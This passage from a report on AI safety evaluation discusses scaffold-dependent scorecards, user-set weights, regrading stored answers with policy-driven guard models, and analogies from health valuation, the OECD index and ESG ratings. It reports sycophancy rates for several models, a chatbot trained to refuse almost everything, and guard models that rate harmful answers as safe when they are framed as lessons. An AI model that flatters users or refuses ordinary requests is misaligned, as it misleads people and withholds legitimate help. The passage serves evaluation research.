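Even the overall scores differ between sources. The designers report that DBRX Instruct, an older model from Databricks, refused 15% of the prompts, but its refusal rate is 25.3% in the leaderboard figures that Yu and colleagues used. Claude 3 Sonnet's rate is lower in the leaderboard figures, at 84.7% rather than 89%. Counting half marks could raise a score but not lower it, so something else must differ, perhaps whether the average is taken over prompts or over categories. Testers should publish their averaging rule along with the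 scores.

### The same model in different software

So far each system has had one failure rate per category, but companies often run a model inside a scaffold, which is software that splits up tasks, gives the model tools or checks its work. Gringras ran six models from February 2026 through four safety tests, covering bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and knowing when to refuse. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored answers.

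Gringras proposes publishing the results as a scorecard, with a row for each safety test and a column for each way of deploying the model. The figures below show how often three of the models resisted agreeing with the user in the sycophancy test, in per cent, so higher is better.

| Model | Direct | Simple tools | Second copy as critic | Question split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 32.2 |
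| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 45.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 29.8 |

Opus does best in the first three columns, but GPT-5.2 does best when the software splits the question into parts. A company that planned to use such software could choose the wrong model if it looked only at the direct results. Averaging over models would hide this, because splitting the question changed the average rate by only 0.4 points across the five models with sycophancy results.

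The scorecard also gives the "number needed to harm", a measure from medicine equal to 1 divided by the increase in the failure rate. Across all four tests, splitting questions raised the failure rate by 7.3 points, or about one extra failure for every 14 questions. This measure is easy to understand, but it shows only the change, not the final result. For example, Llama improved by 18.8 points on sycophancy and still finished behind Opus, which got worse by 16.8.

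A third part of the scorecard records how careful the testers were, including whether they registered their plans in advance and how well their graders agreed. It would be more useful if it also stated the answer format. On 70 sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 beat Opus by 57.1% to 42.1% when the models chose from a list of answers, but Opus won by 75.0% to 60.0% when they wrote their own. Format may also explain part of the loss from splitting questions into parts, since the models working on the parts usually didn't see the list of possible answers. Restoring the list on two of the tests recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models, and none of it for Llama.

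Gringras deliberately leaves out a combined score, based on an estimate of how far the models' overall standing would carry over to other tests and scaffolds. On a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly), the estimate was 0.25, with a 95% range from 0 to 0.88. That is a good reason not to approve a model because of its average on these four tests, but a weaker reason to stop readers from combining the results themselves. The range is so wide partly because the calculation used only five models. And a company that cares about these tests in one setup doesn't need the result to carry over to others, so it can take the results for that setup and weight the tests itself.

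### Tools that let users set the weights

Software that lets people apply their own weights already exists, although these examples measure general quality, not safety. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, mention Dynaboard, a 2021 platform where users could adjust the weights on measures such as accuracy, robustness and efficiency. They also built their own tool for results from LMArena, a website where people vote for which of two chatbots' answers they prefer.

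The analysis started with 135,634 votes on 53 models, from April to July 2025. The prompts were sorted into 8 broad topics, 53 narrower ones and 400 detailed ones. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software. More than 1,000 contained only a greeting, and people still picked a winner in 79% of those. The overall ranking gives all these votes equal weight, so it reflects the mix of prompts that visitors to the site typed.

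Rankings by topic could look quite different from the overall ranking. None of the eight Claude models made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for processing and analysing data. MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics.

Users of the tool choose topics, adjust their weights and see how the ranking changes. They can also open the prompts behind any result. Jung and colleagues asked ten people with experience of AI to choose a model for a particular job using the tool. One found that topics that looked relevant contained subtopics that weren't. Another saw a model with a 100% win rate in mathematics education and dismissed it because there were so few votes, and a third added related topics to get a bigger sample. Two gave some topics double weight.

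Ten people are too few to show whether such a tool leads to better choices, and these ten knew more about AI than many buyers do. But they used much of what a layered report would provide, especially the example prompts and sample sizes. A safety version would need failure rates instead of votes, because people can prefer an unsafe answer. A win rate also depends on which models a system happened to face, so it has the same weakness as rescaling by the best and worst system.

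## Can stored answers be graded again under another definition of harm?

New weights can't correct grades that a reader thinks are wrong, because a weight applies to a whole category. Some readers would find the grading of A's borderline answers too harsh. A reader who finds the grader too lenient has a bigger problem, because the answers they object to are counted as passes, and changing the weights won't reveal them. Suppose a school counts any answer that names a method of self-harm as unsafe, even if it goes on to recommend a helpline, and 50 of B's passing answers do this. By the school's definition, B fails 9% of the time on self-harm rather than 4%. If none of A's passing answers do this, A overtakes B under equal weights, with an average failure rate of 5.0% against 5.33%.

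Grading the stored answers again could solve both problems, and nobody would have to rerun the test.

### From a written rule to a new failure rate

Regrading has five steps:

1. The testers keep every prompt and answer.
2. The party that wants new grades writes its definition of harm as a policy, preferably with examples from both sides of the line.
3. A grader model reads the policy and gives a verdict on each answer.
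4. The party's own raters judge a sample of the answers without seeing those verdicts.
5. The party corrects for the grader's mistakes and recalculates the failure rates, which it can then weight as before.

It's tempting to skip the fourth step, but the results can be badly wrong without it. Let r be the true failure rate under the party's definition, h the share of violations that the grader catches, and f the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags. Then

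measured rate = h·r + f·(1 − r), so r = (measured rate − f) / (h − f).

Suppose a party considers 30 of A's 1,000 answers on hate unsafe, a true rate of 3%. A grader that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable answers would flag 27 of the 30 and about 19 of the other 970. The measured rate would be 4.6%, about 1.5 times the true rate, because most answers are acceptable and even a small error rate on them produces many false alarms.

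The formula recovers the 3% only if the party knows h and f. If its raters check 200 acceptable answers, their estimate of f has a margin of error of about 2 points, which is larger than many of the gaps between systems A to D. The raters could work more efficiently by checking all 46 flagged answers, then spending the rest of their time on a sample of the answers the grader passed.

### Graders that read the policy

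Most guard models learn one definition of harm in training, so changing the definition means training them again. Newer ones take the definition as an input, written as a policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two such models, which anyone can download. They reason about whether a text breaks the user's policy.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which the models applied several policies to each text and had to get all of them right. The larger model did so for 46.3% of texts, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning and 32.5% for the model it was built from. Accuracy on each policy could be much higher. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but if there were ten, and mistakes on each were independent, 46.3% would mean about 93% accuracy per policy.

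OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better than a model working from the policy alone. The model's written reasoning can misstate the policy, so a plausible explanation doesn't prove that it applied the right rule.

*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) stages a debate instead. Software retrieves the policy passages most relevant to an answer. One AI agent argues that the answer is harmful and another defends it, usually for two rounds. A third then scores the answer from 1 to 3 for breaking the rules and from 1 to 3 for practical danger. A total of 2 or 3 means safe, 4 borderline, and 5 or 6 unsafe. This scoring builds in its own definition of harm, in which practical danger counts as much as breaking the rules. An answer that flagrantly breaks a party's rule against insulting religion but couldn't help anyone do physical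 harm might score 3 + 1, which is only borderline.

The researchers tested CourtGuard on an unfamiliar kind of policy by replacing its usual rules with Wikipedia's rules on vandalism and giving it 100 edits, half of them vandalism. It judged 90% of them correctly, the same as the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model, while an ordinary model of the same size got 86%. A gap of four edits could easily be due to chance. Wikipedia's rules are also public, so the underlying models had probably seen them in training. In a second test, a legal expert agreed with CourtGuard on 31 of 33 cases about privacy and copyright law. But the expert reviewed its reasoning and verdicts, which makes agreement more likely than if they had decided the cases independently.

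*SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a grader from Ant Group that handles images as well as text. In its most careful mode, the grader checks whether each rule in the policy applies and whether the content breaks it, then names any broken rule. This takes about 7.3 seconds per item, so it could regrade the 12,000 answers from an AILuminate run in about a day.

The researchers tested it on 2,000 examples with added or removed rules, in four groups of 500. These are the results for the careful mode.

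| Verdict under the default rules | Correct verdict under the new rules | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 75.8% |
| Safe | Safe | 91.6% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 72.2% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 57.0% |

The average is 74%, but when a new rule prohibited something the grader would normally allow, it missed 43% of violations. The general-purpose baseline model missed 62%. A party with stricter rules than the default would therefore get much less reliable grades than the average suggests, and would need to check more of the answers that passed.

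*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, lets operators add a category of harm or widen and narrow an existing one. Its developers report an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that really are violations (precision) with the share of violations that the grader flags (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

On new rules for online shopping, YuFeng-XGuard scored 0.91 and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 0.77. When the developers widened or narrowed existing categories, the scores fell to 0.75 and 0.67. About a third of the items YuFeng-XGuard flagged in that second test were acceptable under the revised rule. Parties with different values will often want this kind of revision, since most already agree that hate is harmful but disagree about where it starts. Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model that reasoned before answering, did slightly better than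 YuFeng-XGuard on both tests, so a party may not need a specialised grader.

### Qwen3Guard's third label

A simpler approach is to mark the answers people are likely to dispute and let each reader decide how to count them. The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes guard models that do this in 119 languages and dialects. They label a text safe, unsafe or controversial, where "controversial" means the verdict may depend on the context or on whose rules apply. A reader can then apply a strict standard by counting controversial texts as unsafe, or a loose one by counting them as safe.

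To find controversial examples, the Qwen team split its training data in half. On each half, it trained stricter and more lenient models by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples, then used them to label the other half. (The report contradicts itself about which ratio makes a model stricter.) When the strict and lenient models disagreed about an example, the team labeled it "controversial". The label therefore marks disagreement between AI models, and the team didn't ask different groups of people whether they also disagreed.

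The two readings still match existing tests surprisingly well. These are F1 scores, out of 100, for the largest Qwen3Guard model and for WildGuard, an older guard model with only two labels.

| Test set | Texts | Qwen3Guard, strict | Qwen3Guard, loose | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | Prompts | 91.4 | 76.0 | 89.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Prompts | 68.8 | 81.3 | 72.1 |
| ToxicChat | Prompts | 68.9 | 82.8 | 70.8 |
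| SafeRLHF | Answers | 70.5 | 64.2 | 64.2 |
| XSTest | Answers | 92.1 | 93.7 | 94.7 |

The strict reading does much better on Aegis, and the loose one on OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat. The Qwen team concludes that public tests and guard models follow inconsistent policies. WildGuard, for instance, fits Aegis well but is too strict for OpenAI Moderation. A grader can therefore score low because its definition of harm differs from the one used to label the test, even if it applies its own definition perfectly.

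An experiment with the middle-sized model supports this. When trained with only two labels, the model scored 70.2 on OpenAI Moderation and 86.1 on Aegis. With the third label, it scored 80.2 and 90.9 under the better reading.

However, choosing the better reading for each test gives Qwen3Guard an advantage. The report gives the largest model an average of 90.0 on seven sets of English prompts, ahead of 87.0 for its closest rival, PolyGuard. With one reading throughout, it would average 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), below PolyGuard. A user might know which reading they want before seeing the results, but then the fair comparison is with a rival tuned to the same policy.

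The inconsistency is larger for prompts than for answers. The Qwen team suggests that some test designers block risky questions, while others allow them and rely on the chatbot to answer safely. On six of the seven sets of English answers, the two readings differ by at most two points, which is encouraging for regrading because it deals with answers. But most of these sets were labelled under fairly similar ideas of harm. On the team's own Chinese set of politically sensitive answers, Qwen3Guard scored 90.4 on the strict reading and WildGuard scored 17.7. Two readings also can't represent every definition, since a party may be strict about religion and relaxed about sex.

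### How wrong graders can be

In *HarmMetric Eval*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested nearly 20 ways of grading answers for harm. For each harmful prompt, they collected four harmful answers and eight they considered harmless. Those eight included refusals, off-topic replies, repetitions of the prompt and empty promises such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with nothing after it. A method got full marks for a prompt only if it rated all four harmful answers as more harmful than all eight others.

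The best method scored 0.823 out of 1. It measured how many words from a sample harmful answer appeared in the tested answer, so very short replies score low. GPT-4o, the best language model given written instructions, scored 0.750. These scores are not accuracy rates. A grader would also score 0.75 if it distinguished every harmful answer from every refusal but rated off-topic and empty replies the same as harmful ones.

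Some apparent mistakes come from the definition of harm, which requires an answer to be unsafe, relevant to the prompt and useful for achieving the prompt's goal. Someone worried about hate might reasonably fail a racist rant that didn't address the question. But it's hard to excuse one GPT-4o grader, which was told to treat empty promises as safe yet gave them an average harm rating of 0.96 out of 1. Newer graders may follow instructions better, but a party can easily include a few empty promises in its checks.

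Grading answers with a second model can change how large a difference between systems looks. The Qwen team trained a small chatbot to be safer in two ways and had two other models grade the results. The figures are percentages for the chatbot without step-by-step reasoning.

| Version of the chatbot | Safe, graded by Qwen3-235B | Safe, graded by WildGuard | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 |
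| Rewarded only for safety | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Rewarded for safety and helpfulness | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 |

The two trained versions look almost equally safe when WildGuard grades their answers, with a gap of 1.9 points, but the gap is 13.2 points when Qwen3-235B grades them. Someone choosing between the versions might accept a gap of 2 points to avoid a chatbot that refuses nearly everything, but hesitate at 13. The rates don't show whether the graders apply different definitions of harm or one of them makes more mistakes. To find out, people would have to read the answers that the graders labeled differently.

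Close comparisons are even more sensitive to regrading. *Train Locally, Learn Together* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training a team of AI agents to resist harmful requests. In one setup, attacks succeeded 25.16% of the time with one method and 25.79% with the other. Those percentages correspond to 40 and 41 successes in 159 attempts, so changing a single grade could produce a tie. The researchers reasonably conclude only that the methods perform similarly, but a leaderboard would still rank one above the other.

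### Mistakes that look like values

Graders can be much worse in some languages than in others, which can distort comparisons that would often hold if the mistakes were the same everywhere. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives WildGuard an F1 score of 74.5 in English and 44.4 in Arabic on one set of answers.

Suppose an English-speaking and an Arabic-speaking party define self-harm the same way, and B's true failure rate is 4% in both languages. If the grader catches 90% of violations in English and 50% in Arabic, and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers in each, the measured failure rates are 4.6% and 3.0%. The parties could mistake the grader's lower accuracy in Arabic for greater tolerance among the Arabic speakers.

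Qwen3Guard's third label, "controversial", could mislead people in a similar way. On a multilingual set of prompts, the largest model's F1 score falls from 92.1 on the strict reading to 74.8 on the loose one in English, and from 88.4 to 43.5 in Arabic. The larger drop in Arabic may occur because the model uses the label more often when it is unsure, rather than because toxicity is more controversial among Arabic speakers.

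A grader can also be unfair to one system. If 20 of C's harmless answers on hate were empty promises and the grader failed them all, C's hate rate would rise from 2% to 4%, and C would rank behind B. A grader can favor a system too. Yang and colleagues found that LlamaGuard, a widely used guard model, gave an average harm rating of only 0.08 to harmful answers presented as educational examples of what not to do. A system that tended to present instructions for a crime as a lesson would therefore look safer than one that gave them plainly.

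The party's raters should therefore check a separate sample for each system and language, and use separate values of h and f for each one. If a difference disappears after the correction, it came from the grader. If it remains, and the raters understood the policy, it is more likely to reflect how the systems behave or what the parties believe.

### Missing questions, dangerous answers and vague rules

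Regrading can't cover topics missing from the original prompts, so a party that cares about one, such as alcohol, still needs new prompts. Stored answers also show only how a system behaved under its original instructions. A developer might be able to satisfy a stricter party by adding a sentence to those instructions, but checking whether that worked would require a new test.

Another obstacle is that some stored answers are too dangerous to publish, although researchers sometimes publish harmful ones. The public dataset from Yang and colleagues includes more than a thousand harmful answers, written to be both useful and unsafe, on subjects such as stealing a neighbour's puppy.

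Supervised access could avoid much of this problem. The party would send its policy and its choice of grader to the testers, who would run the grader on their own computers and return only the verdicts and failure rates. A few of the party's raters could then read a sample of the answers on the testers' premises. Downloadable graders such as gpt-oss-safeguard make this easier, because the party can first test its policy on harmless examples and specify the exact version to use.

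The party would still have to trust the testers to run the grader on every answer and to choose the sample fairly. An independent institution could hold the answers instead, or the two sides could use the kind of secure computing that Google DeepMind is trying out for private tests. Except for material that is illegal even to view, supervised access seems much better than publishing everything or refusing all requests for new grades.

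Vague policies are harder to apply because the grader has to fill in what the party left out. If a policy prohibits "disrespect towards elders" without defining it, the grader will decide whether a joke about a forgetful grandfather counts, probably based on what it learned in training. The new failure rate would then mostly reflect the grader's judgement, even though it was reported under the party's definition. Bai and colleagues warn that ambiguous, incomplete or conflicting rules can produce inconsistent verdicts. Suleymanov and colleagues warn that overly broad rules could lead to automated censorship.

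A party can look for such gaps by giving the same policy to two graders and reading the answers they disagree on. Where the policy doesn't determine the grade, the party's own raters can decide and add their decision to the policy as a rule or an example. They should then test the revised policy on fresh answers, since a policy adjusted until it produces the right grades on one sample may not work on the next.

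## What happened in other fields when users or countries set the weights?

People in other fields already apply their own weights to shared results. Countries have attached their own values to a common health questionnaire since the 1990s. Since 2011, a public website has let anyone rank countries by their own priorities. Investors have long bought competing ratings of the same companies, and researchers have measured how much of the disagreement between those ratings comes from the weights.

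### One questionnaire, many sets of values

The EQ-5D is a short health questionnaire that asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the current version, people pick one of five levels for each, from no problems (1) to extreme problems (5). Someone with slight trouble walking, severe pain and no other problems is in health state 21141. There are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible states.

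Each country decides whether severe pain is worse than being unable to wash, because the answers alone don't rank them. It does this with a value set, which gives every health state a number. Full health is 1, a state as bad as being dead is 0, and worse states are negative. Health economists multiply the value by the years a patient spends in the state to get quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), so four years at 0.75 count as 3 QALYs.

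The values come from interviews with the general public. Roudijk, Donders and Stalmeier (2019), in *Cultural Values*, describe the usual method, the time trade-off. An interviewer asks someone to choose between ten years in a certain health state and ten years in good health, then keeps shortening the time in good health until the person finds it hard to choose. If that happens at seven years, the value u of the state follows from

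10u = 7, so u = 0.7.

When a state seems worse than death, the newer version of the method adds ten good years before it. Suppose a person considers ten good years followed by ten years in the state equal to six good years alone. If a good year counts as 1 and a year in the state counts as u, then 10 + 10u = 6, so u = −0.4. Each person values around ten states, and a statistical model estimates the values of the rest.

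*Comparing the EQ-5D-5L utility index based on value sets of different countries* (Gerlinger, Bamber and colleagues, 2019) scored the answers of 313 patients in a clinical study with 16 value sets. Six of the sets came from countries that had valued the five-level questionnaire directly. Among these, the patients' average ranged from 0.622 with the Dutch set to 0.818 with the Uruguayan one, while the sets from Canada, Japan, Korea and England gave averages between 0.698 and 0.713. The other ten sets were converted from an older three-level version, and their averages ranged from 0.570 (Thailand) to 0.742 (Germany).

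Value sets can also disagree about whether a patient has improved. The second row below follows from the changes Gerlinger and colleagues report.

| Health state | Dutch value | Uruguayan value |
|---|---|---|
| Severe problems on all five questions (44444) | −0.289 | 0.353 |
| Extreme problems with mobility, self-care and usual activities, but no pain or anxiety (55511) | 0.390 | 0.184 |

A patient who moved from the first state to the second would be much better off by Dutch values but worse off by Uruguayan ones. Systems A and C likewise swap places when the weights change.

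The 313 patients answered only once, before treatment, so their answers can't show whether the choice of values changes the verdict on a treatment. *Choice and impact of EQ-5D-5L value set in cost-utility analyses* (Schouten, Frederix and colleagues, 2026) examined this in two trials, one of an exercise programme for 357 people with advanced breast cancer and one comparing two kinds of dialysis in 1,360 people with kidney failure. The new treatment did better on average under every value set, but the size of the benefit varied more. In the cancer trial it ranged from 0.013 to 0.020 QALYs, a difference of about 50%. The choice of values also changed the estimated chance that a treatment was worth its cost, by up to 8 percentage points in one trial and 11 in the other.

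Comparisons between countries were much less stable. When Schouten and colleagues scored everyone in the cancer trial with German values, the Dutch patients had the second-best average of the six countries and the Polish patients had the second-worst. When they scored the same answers with each country's own values, the Polish patients came first and the Dutch last.

AI tests could easily run into this problem. If a Dutch institute and a Polish one each published a combined score for the same chatbot, using local prompts and weights, the scores could differ because of the chatbot's behaviour or because of the weights. To tell which, readers would need both institutes' failure rates, or scores that each institute calculated with the other's weights.

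### Are the differences cultural?

Roudijk and colleagues used 28 valuation studies with about 29,000 respondents to test whether countries' values for health reflect their cultures. For each respondent, they calculated the gap between the average value given to mild health states and the average given to severe ones. The national average of this gap ranged from about 0.4 to 1.2.

They then added two measures from the World Values Survey to their model. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on survival to one on self-expression. If culture explained the differences between countries, the share of variation due to country should have fallen, but it rose from 14.0% to 14.7%. Age and sex also explained very little.

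This doesn't rule out culture, because each country had only one score on each measure and 28 studies are few for detecting a moderate effect. But it is a good reason not to assume that a national difference is cultural. About 86% of the variation was between people in the same study. Some of that is noise, but it fits with Saakyan and colleagues' finding that people from the same cultural zone differed a great deal in their safety ratings. A set of "Japanese weights" for an AI test would be an average over many Japanese people who disagree with each other.

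Survey methods explain part of the difference between countries. In the model, the gap between mild and severe states was 0.118 smaller in studies of the five-level questionnaire, which also used the newer form of the time trade-off. *The EQ-5D-5L valuation study for Trinidad and Tobago* reports that in a 2016 survey, 10% of the people who finished the trade-off tasks refused to give up any time, and so rated every state equal to full health. In a 2023 survey, whose protocol made sure that interviewers explained the task to everyone, only 0.2% did. Many of the earlier respondents may not have understood the question, so the difference between the two sets of values may not mean that people there had become less attached to long life.

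Good surveys can give repeatable results, though. *EQ-5D population norms for England* scored 7,169 people with two value sets for the five-level questionnaire, one for England and one for the whole United Kingdom. The averages differed by only 0.006, and an individual's two scores typically differed by 0.020. This is reassuring, but most people in the UK live in England, so the two sets should be similar.

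The UK is now replacing its old values, with large effects on how cost-effective some medicines appear. NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments are worth their cost, had relied on a survey from the early 1990s. In August 2026 it confirmed that it would adopt the new set, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* by the ABPI, the drug industry's trade association. Researchers had reworked 39 past decisions for NICE using the new values. The cost per QALY fell by a median of 12% for cancer medicines, but rose by 59% for medicines that improve life without extending it, such as treatments for migraine and psoriasis, though the second figure comes from only 11 estimates. The new values are generally higher for poor health, so extra time alive counts for more and relief from symptoms counts for less.

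Nobody can tell from these results how much the British public's priorities have changed, because the questionnaire and the survey method also changed. AI testers who revise their weights could avoid this problem by changing one thing at a time, or at least by scoring some old results both the old way and the new way.

The EQ-5D separates description from valuation, and this is the main idea that carries over. Patients describe their health once, and any country can value the description later. The trade-off question is also worth copying. A tool could ask users how many extra failures on hate they would accept to avoid one on weapons help, which someone who drags a slider to 80% for weapons help may never have considered.

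Other parts of the method fit AI tests less well. The time trade-off works because everyone can answer in years of their own life. The harms in an AI safety test often fall on other people, and there is no obvious equivalent of a year of good health for comparing a pupil in distress with a target of hate speech. The EQ-5D also gives separate values to slight, moderate, severe and extreme problems, whereas most of the AI benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed don't record severity. Finally, health systems have largely settled who chooses the values. France's health authority, for example, asks for the French set, but no one has that role for a chatbot used in 100 countries.

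### A website that let everyone choose

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, launched its Better Life Index in 2011. The index scored each of the OECD's 34 members from 0 to 10 on 11 topics, including housing, income, health and safety. Visitors to the website rated the importance of each topic from 0 to 5, and the site ranked the countries by the weighted average of their scores. The OECD told visitors that they, rather than the OECD, were deciding what makes for a better life.

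Kasparian and Rolland (2012), in *OECD’s “Better life index”*, investigated how much power people gained by setting the weights. For 12 of the 34 countries, another single country scored higher on all 11 topics, so no weights could put them first.

For each country they then looked for the most flattering weights. In mathematical terms, they chose the weights to

maximise L, where the country's score minus each other country's score is at least L,

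with weights that are non-negative and add to 1. Every score is a weighted sum, so all these conditions are linear in the weights. That makes the task a linear program, a type of problem that standard algorithms can solve exactly without trying one weighting after another. If the largest possible L is positive, some weighting puts the country first. Kasparian and Rolland found that 16 countries could come first this way, and that 23 could reach the top three. Turkey could do no better than 15th.

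Twelve countries were dominated and 16 could win under some weights. The other six were not dominated but could never win. This can happen because a country may lose to different rivals under different weights. Suppose three AI systems have failure rates of 0% and 10%, 10% and 0%, and 6% and 6% in two categories. Neither of the first two dominates the third, but under any weights at least one of them has a weighted average failure rate of 5% or less, while the third's is always 6%. Checking for dominance can therefore miss systems that can never win, whereas the linear program finds all of them.

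The linear program shows what is possible, but not how common the necessary weights are. To estimate that, Kasparian and Rolland drew more than 430 million random sets of 11 weights, each between 0 and 5, and counted how often each country came first. These are some of the results from both methods.

| Country | Largest possible lead, in points | Share of random weightings in which it came first |
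|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.97 | 47% |
| Australia | 1.25 | 39% |
| Sweden | 0.63 | 10% |
| United States | 2.16 | 0.6% |
| Korea | 0.0045 | under 0.01% |

Canada, Australia and Sweden took 96% of first places between them. With the right weights, the United States could win by a larger margin than any other country, but it hardly ever won with random weights, presumably because it did extremely well on a few topics and less well on others. A large lead under one weighting is therefore poor evidence that a country, or an AI system, does well by most people's standards.

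However, random weights aren't the same as people's weights. When 11 weights vary independently, they tend to balance out. The chance that any one topic gets more than half of the total weight is 1 in 10!, or about 1 in 3.6 million. Sampling evenly from all weightings that add to 1 would raise the chance to about 1 in 93. So the 96% mostly describes people with fairly balanced priorities, and gives almost no information about someone who cares mainly about one thing. If the test had 11 categories, a weighting like the counterterrorism agency's, with 80% on weapons help, would almost never appear in such a sample. Anyone who publishes an AI system's winning share, the share of all possible weightings under which it ranks first, should state how they drew the weightings.

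Kasparian and Rolland also compared the countries in pairs, using 100,000 random weightings. They report that in 262 of 528 pairs (49.6%), no choice of weights could reverse the order. Judging by their own results, that claim is too strong. Germany, for example, could reach second place, so at most one country can beat it under all weights. Adding up these limits for all 34 countries gives at most 106 pairs with a fixed order. (The total of 528 is also puzzling, since 34 countries make 561 pairs.) The 262 are probably pairs whose order never changed in the 100,000 draws. Even so, only 33 pairs were close, with each country winning between 40% and 60% of the time, so most comparisons didn't depend much on the weights.

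The website's design also limited the possible rankings, because visitors could choose only whole-number weights from 0 to 5. Kasparian and Rolland tried all 363 million combinations. With this restriction, six of the 16 possible winners could no longer come first, and Japan's best possible rank fell to 12th.

### What the visitors chose

By the end of 2017 the site had received more than eight million visits, and about 130,000 people had shared their weights. In *What matters the most to people?*, Balestra, Boarini and Tosetto (2018) found that users in OECD countries cared most about health, education and life satisfaction. Men gave more weight to income than women did, and women gave more to community and work-life balance. Older users cared more about health and safety. Education, jobs and civic engagement were particularly important to users in South America, and personal safety and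 work-life balance to those in the Asia-Pacific region.

These people chose to visit the site and then to share their answers, so they don't represent their countries. *Is the Grass Always Greener on the Other Side of the fence?* (Greco, Ishizaka and colleagues, 2017) describes them as mainly economic experts. The paper used more than 100,000 of the responses to rank the countries in three ways: with the weights of each country's own users, with everyone's weights, and with random weights. The rankings were significantly correlated, and using local priorities didn't make up for a country's bad results. This supports the view that the results mattered more than the weights, though many countries could still change places between significantly correlated rankings.

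The OECD revised the index in 2025, and users now rate each topic from 0 to 10, starting from a default of 5. In the OECD's example, a user rates knowledge and skills at 10 and leaves the other ten topics at 5. Knowledge and skills then gets 10/60 of the weight, or about 17%, and each of the others gets about 8%. A user who wants to give one topic more than twice the weight of each of the others has to lower the others' ratings.

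The index still rescales each indicator so that the worst value gets 0 and the best gets 1, so a newcomer can change the order of two others, as the example of system E showed. Rescaling can also exaggerate small differences. Kasparian and Rolland point out that Mexico scored 0 for leisure time in the original index, although its people had only about two hours a week less than those in the best countries. A topic with three indicators rarely averages near 0 or 1, because few countries are best or worst on all three, so it affects the ranking less than a topic with one indicator and the same weight. The OECD warns that different versions of the index aren't comparable.

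AI testers could easily use both of Kasparian and Rolland's methods, since the arithmetic needs only the table of failure rates. They could skip the rescaling, because failure rates already share a scale on which zero has a clear meaning. But they can't assume that weights will matter as little as they did for countries. Rich countries tend to have good housing, health and schools together, so many comparisons come out the same whatever the weights. In the invented example, only one of the six pairs, B and D, keeps the same order under any weights. Developers can also retrain a system to suit a test in a way that a country can't rebuild its housing, and they have more to gain from searching for weights that favor them.

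### Six agencies, one set of companies

In both of those cases, everyone started from the same data. Environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings of companies are closer to AI testing today, because each rating agency chooses its own topics, measurements and weights. Investors use these ratings to decide which companies' shares to buy.

ESG rating agencies disagree widely. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon's 2020 draft of *Aggregate Confusion* compared six of them on 924 companies and found an average correlation of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement. For credit ratings, which estimate whether a borrower will repay, the figure was 0.99. The draft splits the disagreement into scope, measurement and weights. Disagreement about AI safety has almost the same three parts, with grading in place of measurement.

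The researchers first sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 65 shared categories, such as water use and product safety, and kept separate any indicators that only one agency used. For each agency, they averaged a company's indicators in each category to get a category score. They then estimated each agency's weights by finding the non-negative weights that best reproduced its overall ratings from the category scores. A simple weighted sum accounted for 79% to 99% of the variation in ratings, depending on the agency.

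They could now split the difference between two agencies' ratings of a company:

- The scope part comes from categories that only one of the agencies includes.
- The measurement part is the difference in their scores on the shared categories, using the same weights for both.
- The weight part is what remains.

For example, the agency Asset4 rated the mining company Barrick Gold 0.52, slightly above average, and KLD rated it −1.10, well below. The gap between the estimated ratings was 1.60. Differences in scope, such as only Asset4 considering taxes, contributed 0.41. Differences in measurement, such as the agencies' very different scores for how Barrick pays its executives, contributed 0.77. Differences in weights contributed the other 0.42.

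The same calculation works for an AI system. Suppose one tester counts A's borderline answers on hate as unsafe and weights the categories equally, which gives A a score of 5.0. Another counts those answers as safe, which lowers A's hate rate by 6 points to 3%, and uses the 80/10/10 weighting. A then scores 1.6. Using the average of the two weightings, the difference in grading accounts for 1.3 points of the 3.4-point gap, and the difference in weights accounts for the other 2.1. This split depends on which weights are applied to the difference in hate rates. Grading would account for 2.0 points with the first tester's weights and 0.6 with the second's.

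Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon attributed 56% of the divergence to measurement, 38% to scope and 6% to weights in the final version of *Aggregate Confusion* (2019, revised until 2022). The order of measurement and scope is less certain than these figures suggest, since one method in the 2020 draft put scope slightly ahead. The share for weights also depends on the method. In the draft, differences in weights moved a rating by an average of 0.34 standard deviations, which is not negligible, compared with 0.54 for measurement and 0.48 for scope. The three effects partly cancel out, so these averages don't add up to the total. Weights still had the smallest effect in both versions.

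Some of the disagreement about measurement concerned plain facts. Whether different people serve as a company's chief executive and chair is public information, yet the agencies' scores for it correlated at only 0.59. Their scores for taxes correlated at 0.04. Some agencies tended to reach opposite conclusions, as Sustainalytics and Vigeo Eiris did on lobbying.

Berg and colleagues also found that an agency's overall impression of a company influenced its scores on particular topics. The company's identity explained 22% of the variation in category scores, and the agency's general view of that company explained another 15 or 16 percentage points. One possible reason is that agencies usually assign an analyst to a company rather than to a topic, so the same person judges its record on water, wages and bribery.

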